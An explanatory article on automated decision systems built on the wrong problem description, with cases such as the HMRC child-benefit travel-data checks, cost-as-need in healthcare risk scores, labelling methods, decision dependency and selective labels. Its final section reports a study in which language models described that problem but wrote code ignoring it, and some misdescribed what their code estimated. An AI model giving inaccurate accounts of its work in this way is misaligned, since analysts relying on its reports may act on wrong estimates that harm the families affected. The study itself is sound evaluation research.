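# Automated decisions built on the wrong algorithm or problem description

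## What does it mean to automate the wrong problem?

An automated decision is one that an organisation hands, in whole or in part, to software. Public agencies use such software to assess benefit claims and visa applications, banks use it to grant credit, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, police forces to plan patrols, and trading firms to place orders. The software may apply a rule that people wrote or a model, which is a formula that a computer has fitted to past cases. Either can run exactly as its designers intended and still treat people wrongly if the designers started from a false account of the problem.

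That account is the problem description, a statement of what the organisation has to decide, for whom, from which data and by what measure of success. A mismatch is a gap between the problem the system solves and the problem the organisation needs solved. Mismatches are hard to detect because checking the software only against its own description won't reveal them.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts a decision as partly automated even if the software only gives a score or summary to an officer who then decides. It covers simple rules as well as artificial intelligence. The guide exempts systems that merely "automate calculations" or apply clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. This exemption assumes that the calculation matches the law, which was not the case in Australia's Robodebt scheme, where debts were raised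 against welfare recipients by averaging their annual income.

How a mismatch arises depends on what the organisation is automating. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes three cases. Programmers may translate an existing written rule into code. They may train a model to imitate past human judgments, as with software that grades essays the way teachers did. Or they may train it to predict an outcome, such as loan repayment, and let the organisation act on the prediction. A translated rule can depart from the policy behind it. A model that imitates graders can learn to favour long words, as they did, without learning to recognise a sound argument. The usefulness of a prediction is limited by the choice of outcome to predict.

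### Why organisations automate

British Child Benefit shows why the case for automation is strong. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays it to about 6.9 million families. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC overpaid an estimated £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending, mostly because families had not reported a change in their circumstances. A parent can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16. If the family emigrates in the meantime, caseworkers won't find out from the file.

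HMRC matched its claimants against the Home Office's records of international travel. After a pilot in 2024, it projected savings of £14 for every £1 spent, while the Treasury and the Cabinet Office usually expect at least £3. The alternative was to find the few thousand ineligible claimants by making every family reconfirm its eligibility from time to time, which would have burdened millions of people.

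Automation can also make decisions more consistent, because software applies the same scheme every time. Two caseworkers can reach different results on identical facts, and so can the same caseworker on different days. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that this inconsistency is unfair to the person assigned to the stricter official and stops people from planning their lives around the rules. On well-defined prediction tasks, statistical models have also often beaten experienced professionals. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* aims for decisions that are more efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable, and the problems discussed below do not make those aims unreasonable.

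### The chain of choices

An imaginary benefits office tops up low wages. Claimants report their average monthly earnings, and employers file payroll records. The office suspects that some claimants under-report, so it commissions software to compare their reports with the payroll records and flag overpayments. Getting from that suspicion to the first letter to a claimant involves seven choices.

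| Choice | What the office settles on | How it can be wrong while the software runs as written |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Recover money paid in error | The law requires correct payment in both directions, and the office never finds the people it underpays |
| Target | Payroll earnings above reported earnings | Some earnings do not count against the benefit, so a difference need not be an overpayment |
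| Data | Payroll records by date of payment | Back pay for work in March appears as income in July |
| Rule or model | Compare one calendar month at a time | People paid every four weeks receive two pay packets in one month of the year |
| Threshold | Flag any difference above £50 | Managers picked £50 to fill the staff's week, without weighing missed overpayments against false accusations |
| Action | Deduct from the next payment | The flag is good enough to justify a question and too weak to justify taking money |
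| Route of review | 28 days to object | The office treats silence as agreement, though some letters went to old addresses |

The target is the quantity that a rule calculates or a model predicts. Here, no database records whether someone was overpaid, so the target is a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure.

Suppose a cleaner earns £900 every four weeks. Thirteen pay packets make £11,700 a year, so she truthfully reports an average of £975 a month. In most months payroll shows £900 and the office doesn't flag her. In the month with two paydays, payroll shows £1,800, the software subtracts £975, and the office flags her for £825. She owes nothing, even though the payroll record and the subtraction are both correct.

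HMRC's travel-data exercise had several of the same links, but staff and computers shared the work. The Home Office gave HMRC the names of claimants who appeared to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. Its records came mainly from passenger details that carriers collect before departure, so they showed intended travel, and someone who cancelled a trip could look like an emigrant. The Home Office had warned that the data could not establish residency on its own. In the pilot, experienced staff therefore first checked the payroll system for signs that claimants still worked in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone.

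Those staff were not available for the first full rollout, from August 2025, so HMRC used temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too difficult for them to do at the start and moved it to the end of the process, but still suspended payments on the day it opened an enquiry. Families who had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home over the land border from the Republic were among those whose payments were suspended. The National Audit Office estimates that 38% of the 23,794 enquiries ended in a finding of ineligibility, while 59% of the claimants, roughly 14,000 families, proved eligible or dropped out once HMRC checked payroll.

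The pilot had found 54% ineligible on the same basis. HMRC attributes the fall to its later decision to accept confirmation by telephone, so moving the check cannot be the only cause of the lower hit rate. Moving the check does explain why people with a British payslip on file had their payments stopped before anyone looked for the payslip.

### Bugs, slips and misuse

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), write that a service can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. A coding bug causes the first kind of failure. If a programmer at the benefits office had typed a plus sign instead of a minus, a colleague could have found the mistake by comparing the code with the specification. The same colleague would find nothing wrong in the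 cleaner's case, because the specification calls for a calendar month and the code uses one.

The line between a bug and a mismatch is blurred in practice, because policies are often too vague to code directly and programmers fill the gaps with their own judgments. The legal scholar Danielle Citron described this danger in work that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan draw on. Whether the result is a bug or a mismatch depends on whether anyone wrote down what the policy meant.

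The cleaner's case also differs from random error. A caseworker who reads a 3 as an 8 makes a slip that a second caseworker would probably not repeat, and such slips affect all sorts of claimants, some of whom gain. The error in the cleaner's case affects everyone with her pay cycle, always in the same direction. Running the check again reproduces it, and more data of the same kind will only make the office surer of the wrong figure. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, also discussed in the textbook, distinguish two senses in which a decision can be arbitrary: the decision-maker may apply criteria inconsistently, or may apply them consistently without good reason, like a coach who picks a running team by shoe colour. Automation is a good remedy for inconsistency, but if there is no good reason for the criteria, it only ensures that they are applied every time.

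Misuse means using a system outside the conditions it was built for. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) sorted 283 reported failures of AI and data-driven products from 2012 to 2021, and separated design faults from implementation faults and from problems that began after launch. In one of their examples, the Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial-recognition searches in a single year. The officers were at fault, but Raji and colleagues also count the case as a product failure, because the makers could have anticipated bad photographs and built in warnings or error messages. That seems right, since a problem description that assumes ideal users is open to question.

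If the benefits office privately wants to cut spending whether or not people are entitled to the money, its software may serve that aim very well. The system then does what the organisation wants, so the objection is to the aim itself, and giving the software a better target will not resolve it.

Some systems are wrong from the start, as the calendar-month rule was. Others work at first but suffer drift, a change after launch in the cases they receive or in the relation between inputs and outcome. A large employer switching from monthly to four-weekly pay would cause drift. An organisation can also change a system without noticing. Between HMRC's pilot and its rollout, the period covered by the travel matching grew from the previous 12 months to the previous five years. The change was unplanned, and because the match rate stayed about the same, HMRC did not discover it until after the rollout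 had begun. The gap at the Irish land border, by contrast, was probably there from the start, with the early payroll check hiding part of it. The Government of Canada requires departments to treat a significantly modified system as a new one, and a change in the population it covers counts as a significant modification.

### The error of the third kind

Statisticians call a false alarm an error of the first kind and a missed effect an error of the second kind. In 1957 A. W. Kimball, a statistician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, added one more. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, defined it as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem" and conceded that the definition sounded almost ludicrous. (The label had a rival meaning already: Frederick Mosteller had used it in 1948 for rejecting a hypothesis correctly but for the wrong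 reason.)

Kimball's examples came from consulting work. In one, a geneticist wanted to know whether neutrons cause more mutations than gamma rays at a given dose. The neutron beam contained about 7% gamma radiation, so he cut the recorded neutron dose by 7% and asked a young statistician to compare the two slopes, which the statistician did competently. But the geneticist had corrected only the dose. The count still included mutations caused by the stray gamma rays, so the comparison was no longer between neutrons and gamma rays. Asking what "corrected" meant would have exposed the problem. Kimball blamed poor communication between researchers who think a full explanation would waste time and statisticians who do not press for one.

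Talking more is not always enough, because the client may not have a single question in mind. Hand (1994), in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, considers translating the client's problem into a statistical one to be among the hardest parts of an analysis, and shows how much the result can depend on it. In a trial of two drugs for stomach ulcers, 11 patients in each group dropped out because of side effects. Among those who stayed, 11 of 18 recovered on the first drug and 13 of 15 on the second, or 61% against 87%. If the dropouts count as failures, the recovery rates are 11 of 29 and 13 of 26, or 38% against 50%. The first comparison measures how well the drugs work in people who can tolerate them. A doctor deciding what to prescribe needs the second, but checking the arithmetic would not reveal this, because both calculations are correct.

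*Deluded data science*, in *Significance*, repeats a remark attributed to the statistician George Box that every analysis contains a big approximation and a small one. The big one is between the real problem and the problem as stated. The small one, which gets most of the technical effort, is between the stated problem and its solution.

Systems theorists extended the idea beyond consulting. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, defined the error as a probability, the chance that someone solves the wrong problem instead of the one that needed solving. They proposed to study it by varying how one represents the problem and observing how that probability changes. *Dialectical Decision Theory*, in *Management Science*, proposed a dialectical method for minimizing such errors.

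Accuracy figures for automated decisions cover only errors of the first and second kinds, false flags and missed flags. An office counts these errors against its own target, so the cleaner counts as a correct flag. The office can find very few errors this way and still not know whether the target was the right one.

### Why automation enlarges the harm

People solved wrong problems long before computers, but automation increases the scale of the error for three connected reasons. A single mistaken choice recurs in every similar case, faster processing lets more cases through before anyone objects, and the people who used to notice oddities can no longer act on them. An American system for deciding who should receive a state-funded carer had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for a claimant who was an amputee. A caseworker with discretion can see that this answer defeats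 the purpose of the question, but the software has only the recorded answer. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call such systems brittle because their designers must decide in advance everything that will count.

A rough formula shows how these factors combine:

harm = decisions per week × share wrong × cost of each × weeks until stopped

Suppose the invented office flags 2,000 claimants a week, that 10% of the flags are wrong in the same way as the cleaner's, and that each wrong deduction costs the claimant £150 in borrowing, fees and lost time. Together, claimants lose £30,000 a week. If the office takes 30 weeks to recognise the pattern, it will have made 6,000 wrong decisions, costing claimants £900,000.

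If caseworkers did the job by hand, flagging 100 claims a week and getting 15% of them wrong, the harm over the same 30 weeks would be £67,500. The software made fewer mistakes per decision but did more than 13 times the damage. It also examined 20 times as many claims, and if its other flags were sound it recovered far more public money, so the comparison does not show that the office should have kept its caseworkers. It does show how much the harm depended on how long the errors went unnoticed, the factor the office could most nearly control. If someone had recognised the pattern after three weeks, the software's harm would have been £90,000.

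The formula is crude. It gives a household's tenth wrong deduction the same weight as its first, though a family that misses the rent twice may lose its home. It also leaves out overpayments that the software fails to flag. The "share wrong" is the most troublesome term, because for a mismatch, an estimate based on the office's own records will be near zero.

### A Bayesian framework for automation risk

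Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a more formal version. They write the expected loss per decision as

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

where P(F) is the chance that the system fails, P(H | F, A) the chance that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] the average severity of the harm when it occurs. The level A runs from 0 to 1. It is the highest of three scores: how much authority the system has to decide, how hard it is for people to override it, and how slowly they detect failures.

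The proof is short. If there is no loss without harm, the expected loss equals the chance of harm times its average severity. The chance of harm splits into a part that follows a failure and a part that does not. The formula follows because Srivastava and Sah assume that the second part is zero and that P(F) is the same at every level of automation. They also show that, if every failed output that takes effect does harm, the middle term is the chance that a failed output takes effect. An organisation can influence that chance directly, with approval steps or a quick way to switch the system off.

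Their worked example is a lender with 1,000 applications a month, a failure rate of 3% and an average severity of $50,000. With almost no human oversight, 85% of failures take effect, and the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per decision. With human review of the larger loans, 15% take effect and the loss falls to $225. Review therefore saves $1,050 per decision and costs $100. All of these inputs are assumptions. Their other example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty installation reactivated old code (a bug, in the terms used above). From that one loss they derive a failure probability of 0.98. This estimate is unreliable because one disaster is not enough to estimate an average, and because they use the automation score of 0.9 as though it were the probability of harm.

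Srivastava and Sah themselves doubt the assumption that P(F) does not depend on A. Highly automated systems may get more rigorous testing, or they may meet more unusual cases because they handle more volume. Srivastava and Sah suggest that heavy automation may have discouraged testing at Knight Capital. They leave the empirical work to others.

By their own numbers, if full automation raised the lender's failure rate from 3% to 5%, the expected loss would be $2,125 per decision, and the case for review would be stronger. But the consistency of software could reduce failures instead. Review costs $325 per decision, including the remaining losses, so full automation would be cheaper if its failure rate fell below about 0.8%. That fourfold improvement would be large, but not absurd for a task where tired people copy figures between forms.

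There is a more basic reason to doubt that mismatches are independent of automation. A caseworker can interpret a loose instruction such as "find people we have overpaid" as each file requires. Software needs a stated target, period and threshold, and any of these can misstate the problem. But being explicit sometimes helps. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, whose study Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite, found that American housing authorities ranked veterans above households with severe rent burdens and rarely explained why. An explicit target would have forced the authorities to say what they were trying to achieve. Automation can therefore raise or lower the chance of a mismatch, and probably does one or the other.

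HMRC's experience is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. When the exercise grew, staffing problems led HMRC to move the payroll check, which made a false match more likely to stop a family's payments. The longer matching period may also have produced more false matches, from people who had been away years earlier and returned. If so, the number of false matches and the chance that each would stop payments rose together. But HMRC changed several things at once, and it is unclear whether the level of automation was one of them.

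The assumption that harm requires failure matters even more here. If "failure" means that the software departs from its specification, then P(F) and the expected loss are both zero in the cleaner's case, even though the office goes on taking her money. The framework can cover her case only if failure includes an inadequate specification, as it does for Avižienis and colleagues. Srivastava and Sah appear to accept this, since they list a misspecified model among the lender's possible failures. But P(F) then includes the chance that the specification is inadequate, which the lender cannot get from its test results, so the 3% at the start of the calculation becomes the hardest number in it to obtain.

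## How does an organisation come to predict the wrong thing?

It is hard to estimate how likely a specification is to be inadequate, partly because outsiders rarely see one being developed. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives an unusually close view of the process. One of the two worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company, which they call DataVector, and interviewed its analysts, managers and executives.

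### How a target gets negotiated

One of DataVector's subsidiaries, CarCorp (also a pseudonym), collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them, but the staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Since dealers had different approval rules, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them.

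This was a sensible target, but CarCorp could not train a model on it. The company processed nearly two million leads in 2017, but few dealers reported which ones they had approved, because they had little to gain from reporting. The data scientists told the business team to invest in collecting dealers' decisions. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they already had.

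They settled on credit scores. CarCorp had these for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges, because American law barred it from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent. Suppliers also used different ranges, so one might use 451–500 and another 476–525. Then the business analysts pointed to some market research, backed by word of mouth, which suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the odds of approval. The task became sorting people into those above 500 and those below, so the data scientist no longer had to reconcile most of the ranges.

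Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies. The credit score stood in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for whether the person could get finance, which stood in for quality. Each step was plausible, but someone with a score of 480 now counted as a bad lead, even if a particular dealer would have accepted them. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that the matching version was fairer. It would have reproduced the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, whereas the cut-off might have sent dealers some customers they would otherwise have overlooked.

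For mundane reasons, the company used the data it already had. Getting dealers to share their decisions would have taken time and new incentives. The company could have bought richer data from the credit bureau Experian, but the data scientist could not tell whether it would help without having it, and nobody wanted to pay for it without knowing. Passi and Barocas found that the staff did not explicitly debate the ethics of the different targets, and that cost, business requirements and the available data influenced the choice much more.

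CarCorp halted the project because the model was barely better than chance for people near the cut-off, not because anyone doubted the cut-off itself. By then one analyst was attributing the failure to the difficulty of telling different kinds of bad credit apart, and the explanation no longer mentioned the dealers. This is a single project that never reached the public, so it is evidence of how a prediction target can change, but not of how much harm results. Passi and Barocas report similar dynamics in several of the company's other projects.

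### Cost in place of need

A similar choice of target did reach patients in American healthcare. Many hospitals run care-management programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and attention from nurses. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used algorithms for selecting patients for care-management programmes. The study used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. It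 automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and doctors considered the others above the 55th.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia. Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

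Both findings can be true because the hospital spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients, so an accurate forecast of spending would understate Black patients' needs. To explain the lower spending, Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers such as transport and the demands of work, lower trust in the health system, and differences in how doctors perceive and treat Black patients.

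To find out how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
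| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonable by the usual measures and their predictions were highly correlated, but the choice of target almost doubled the share of Black patients in the group.

Obermeyer and colleagues also estimated who would have qualified automatically if equal scores had meant equal illness. They replaced White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The calculation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a model would have to predict, so the 26.7% in the table is probably a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

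Doctors' review made little difference to the share of Black patients in the programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

Cost was an understandable choice because sicker patients do cost more on average, the programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost to judge the accuracy of ten leading products, including this one. But care management saves money mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Total cost was therefore a doubtful target even for a hospital with no interest in racial equality.

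When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper was published, they were working on a better measure of health for a future version of the product.

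Fixed criteria can rest on bad proxies too. Takaful, a Jordanian poverty-relief programme, assesses a family's need from records such as its income and spending. According to a Human Rights Watch report described in Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, a family with a car was less likely to receive money than an otherwise identical family without one. Owning a car less than five years old disqualified a family, although many families needed a car to get to work or to fetch water and firewood.

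### Labels collected for another question

Some models learn from labels, the answers that people attach to past cases. Suppose a school wants software to detect outfits that break its dress code. It could ask people whether each photograph shows a violation, or ask them only whether it shows a short skirt and then apply the rule against short skirts automatically. Factual labels like the second kind are attractive because they are often cheap, sometimes already exist, and sound more objective. If the rule depends only on the facts, the two methods should give the same result.

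Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared two methods of labelling rule violations. They wrote four rules, covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule they collected 2,000 images or texts and had 20 people label each one under each method. In one method, people reported which features were present without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted any reported feature as a violation. In the other, people read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then gave their reasons.

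The people who only described the items produced more violations. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Knowing the rule affected even the facts people reported. For 11 of the 12 features, people judging a violation were less likely to say that the feature was present. Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group the purpose of the description, for instance that dogs should suit small indoor spaces, but a significant difference remained. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could hurt someone.

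This matters most in close cases. If 11 of 20 people describe a dog as large but only 8 of 20 think it breaks the building's rule, a majority vote on the descriptions bans a dog that most people asked about the rule would have allowed.

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on both sets of labels and tested them against people's direct judgments of new items. The models trained on descriptions were less accurate and raised more false alarms. Their accuracy fell as much as if the researchers had corrupted 20–40% of the labels or thrown away 50–95% of the training data.

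Whether the harsher models were wrong depends on what the organisation wants. Balagopalan and colleagues treat direct judgments as correct because the software is meant to reproduce human judgment. A landlord who wants strict enforcement could reply that the describers followed the rule and the judges were too lenient. That argument has some merit when a rule sets a fixed measurement, such as a weight limit. It is weaker when a rule uses words like "large" or "short", because nobody can say how short is too short without considering what the rule is for.

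The rules were invented, and all the labellers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, so the gap may differ for trained officials. It is also unclear how often organisations make this mistake, because few disclose how they obtained their labels. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that it is standard practice, but they could identify only a few examples, including systems for checking clothing on construction sites and for supervising online exams.

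### Outcomes that earlier decisions changed

Even an accurate record of the right outcome can mislead if earlier decisions shaped that outcome, because the record does not show what would have happened otherwise. This problem is called decision dependency. For example, if the care-management programme had made its patients healthier, their records would have understated how ill they would have been without it. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind. The effect may well be large in other settings, since organisations intervene to change what happens.

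Consider a child-welfare hotline. A worker takes a call about a child and decides whether to open an investigation, which may bring the family counselling, home visits and other services. The worker needs to know how likely the child is to come to harm if nobody investigates. Let X stand for what the agency knows about the child at the time of the call, T for the decision (1 if the agency investigates, 0 if not) and Y for the recorded outcome (1 for harm, 0 for none). Y(0) is the outcome that the child would have without an investigation. There are then two quantities that a model could estimate:

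- E[Y | X] is the average recorded outcome for children with features X, under whatever mix of decisions the agency made in the past.
- E[Y(0) | X] is the average outcome for the same children if the agency had investigated none of them.

A model trained in the usual way on all the records estimates E[Y | X], but the worker needs E[Y(0) | X]. The two give opposite answers in the following invented example.

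| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children the agency investigated | 80, of whom 8 came to harm (10%) | 10, of whom 1 came to harm (10%) |
| Children it did not investigate | 20, of whom 12 came to harm (60%) | 90, of whom 27 came to harm (30%) |
| Recorded risk, E[Y \| X] | 20 of 100 (20%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |
| Risk without investigation, E[Y(0) \| X] | 60% | 30% |

Group B looks more at risk in the records, but without investigations group A would face twice group B's risk. Group A looks safe because the agency investigated most of its children, and the investigations worked.

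Suppose the agency now receives calls about another 100 children from each group and can investigate 100 in total. If it prioritises by recorded risk, it will investigate group B, where 10 children will come to harm, and leave group A alone, where 60 will, for a total of 70. If it prioritises by risk without investigation, it will investigate group A, where 10 will come to harm, and leave group B alone, where 30 will, for a total of 40. The old practice led to 48 harmed children with 90 investigations, so if the agency trusted the ordinary model, 22 more children would come to harm despite 10 more investigations.

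The 60% and 30% come from the children whom the agency did not investigate. Using them to represent everyone in their group requires four assumptions, which Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, set out:

- Consistency: if the agency did not investigate a child, the recorded outcome is the outcome without an investigation, so Y = Y(0) when T = 0.
- No interference: investigating one child does not affect the outcome of another. Siblings could easily violate this.
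- Conditional ignorability: among children with the same X, those the agency investigated would have fared the same, on average, as the others if it had left them alone. Formally, Y(0) and T are independent given X.
- Overlap: for every X that matters, there was some chance that the agency would not investigate, so P(T = 0 | X) > 0.

It follows that

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

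Ignorability justifies the first step, consistency justifies the second, and overlap ensures that there are cases to average. In practice, the remedy is to train the model only on cases without an intervention. An equivalent method estimates the outcome for the whole group by giving each of those cases a weight of 1 / P(T = 0 | X). In group A, each child whom the agency left alone has a weight of five, so the 12 harmed children count as 60 out of 100.

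Ignorability is usually the hardest assumption to defend. A worker may open an investigation because they hear panic in a caller's voice, which the database doesn't record. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) discusses how such unrecorded factors complicate the use of past outcomes. If workers investigated the more worrying children within each group, the children they didn't investigate were safer than average, and the 60% is too low.

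Without ignorability, the example gives only a range for each group's risk. Group A's is 12% to 92%, because anywhere from none to all of its 80 investigated children might have come to harm without help. Group B's is 27% to 37%. Group A is still certain to be at greater risk if more than about 31% of its investigated children would have come to harm without help, which is roughly half the rate among those the agency left alone. The rate would be lower than that only if workers were picking out the safer children to investigate. The ranking of the groups is therefore much more secure than the figure of 60%.

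### Outcomes that nobody could record

In the hotline example, the agency records an outcome for every child. Often, though, one of the possible decisions leaves no outcome to record, a problem researchers call selective labels. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives lending and hiring as examples. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how well a candidate works only after hiring them. Child-welfare agencies can face both problems at once. They can record a new call about any child, but *Ground(less) Truth* points out that some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear only for children whose cases they investigated.

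Suppose a bank's loan officers lent to people with irregular incomes only if they knew them personally, and nearly all of those borrowers repaid. A model trained on the bank's records would rate such borrowers as safe and approve strangers whom the officers would have refused.

Weighting can correct for some of this if the records contain whatever guided the officers. It can't correct for a type of applicant whom the bank always refused, because there are no repayment records to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail here even if the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. They propose filling in some of the missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they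 know something relevant, but if they share a prejudice, the model will be trained on it as though it were fact.

Differences between decision-makers can supply some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which relied on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random and on some judges releasing more defendants than others. A lenient judge's records include people a stricter one would have jailed. The researchers could therefore take the defendants released by lenient judges, let an algorithm choose which of them to jail until it was as strict as a stricter judge, and compare the results. They found that algorithms could do better than some judges at reducing reoffending.

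Such comparisons are still limited because judges may see things in court that the records omit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that the data may then narrow an algorithm's performance only to a range. Getting a single figure requires assumptions much like ignorability and overlap. A bank can also lend to some applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay. A child-welfare agency would find it much harder to justify leaving children in possible danger to get better data.

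### Language models that write the prediction code

Analysts now ask large language models to write code for predictive models, and may also let them choose the target. In an experiment by Anthropic, expert analysts mostly adopted the outcome measure that their AI agent favoured. Zhang and Coston tested whether language models handle decision dependency. They used 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones that September. In the three settings they tested, the right targets were the chance of another hotline call about a child within six months if the agency did not investigate, a patient's healthcare costs without a care-management programme, and a jobseeker's earnings without a training course.

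Each request described a dataset, explained its columns, showed ten rows and asked for Python code. Seven versions of the prompt differed only in how much guidance they gave. Even the version without guidance contained clues. For child welfare, it asked for predictions that would "inform future screening decisions", and its column descriptions stated that investigated families were referred for services over the following six months.

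Zhang and Coston sent each version to each model 30 times per dataset and collected 9,240 responses, including those for a second child-welfare dataset that they report separately. They had another language model check, without running the code, whether it used an acceptable method, such as training only on untreated cases. The checking model agreed with a human reader on 104 of 105 responses in the main check of the newer models. The table shows the percentage of responses with acceptable code, first for the older models and then for the newer ones. It leaves out responses in which older models declined to rank individual children.

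| Guidance in the prompt | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 23 | 0 / 2 | 20 / 78 |
| How the decision affects outcomes, in plain words | 51 / 100 | 57 / 99 | 51 / 99 |
| The same, with the target named briefly | 56 / 99 | 67 / 99 | 79 / 100 |
| The same, with the target defined in full | 68 / 100 | 72 / 99 | 78 / 100 |
| Target in formal notation, with the ignorability assumption | 93 / 100 | 96 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
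| Instruction to train on untreated cases | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Formal target, assumption and instruction together | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 |

With full instructions, 99–100% of responses used acceptable code. The newer models needed only a plain description of the setting, a large improvement over models tested a month earlier. But that description included the possibility that outcomes depend on the screening decision, and an analyst who knows to include this has already noticed the problem. For an analyst who hasn't noticed it, the relevant results are in the top row.

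The newer models also varied widely. Without guidance, Claude Opus 5.5 produced acceptable child-welfare code in 24 of 30 responses, Claude Fable 5.1 in 7, GPT-6 Sol in 3, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on the employment task because its data come from a famous job-training study, which researchers who study cause and effect have discussed for decades and which may have been in the models' training data. If so, the 78% is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar dataset.

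The 2% for healthcare may matter least, although it looks worst. Only 0.9% of the patients were in the care programme, so including them in the training data would barely change most predictions, though it could matter for the sickest patients, whom such programmes target. About half of the children in the hotline data had received an investigation, so leaving them out could change the results substantially.

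Many responses described the problem correctly but included code that did nothing about it. Among the newer models without guidance, this happened in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses. Of GPT-6 Astra's 30 child-welfare responses, 28 explained the problem and none dealt with it. In one employment response, the code used everyone's earnings, whether or not they had been trained, with a warning below it that the model "does not estimate earnings without training".

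The prompt literally asked for a prediction of the recorded outcome, which is probably why the models provided one and explained the difficulty in a note. Such a note is honest and could be useful. Of the 86 child-welfare responses of this kind, 63 stated that the code did not estimate risk without intervention, as did all 21 in employment but only 25 of 60 in healthcare. An analyst who reads the warning can ask for different code, but one who just runs the code gets the equivalent of the 20% and 28% in the hotline example. The exchange also ended after one message, so a model that asked what the predictions were for, as Kimball wanted statisticians to do, would have received no answer.

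When the prompt described the setting in plain words, 8.1% of the older models' responses wrongly described the code as estimating the right target or misdescribed it in some other way, compared with 0.15% of the newer models' responses.

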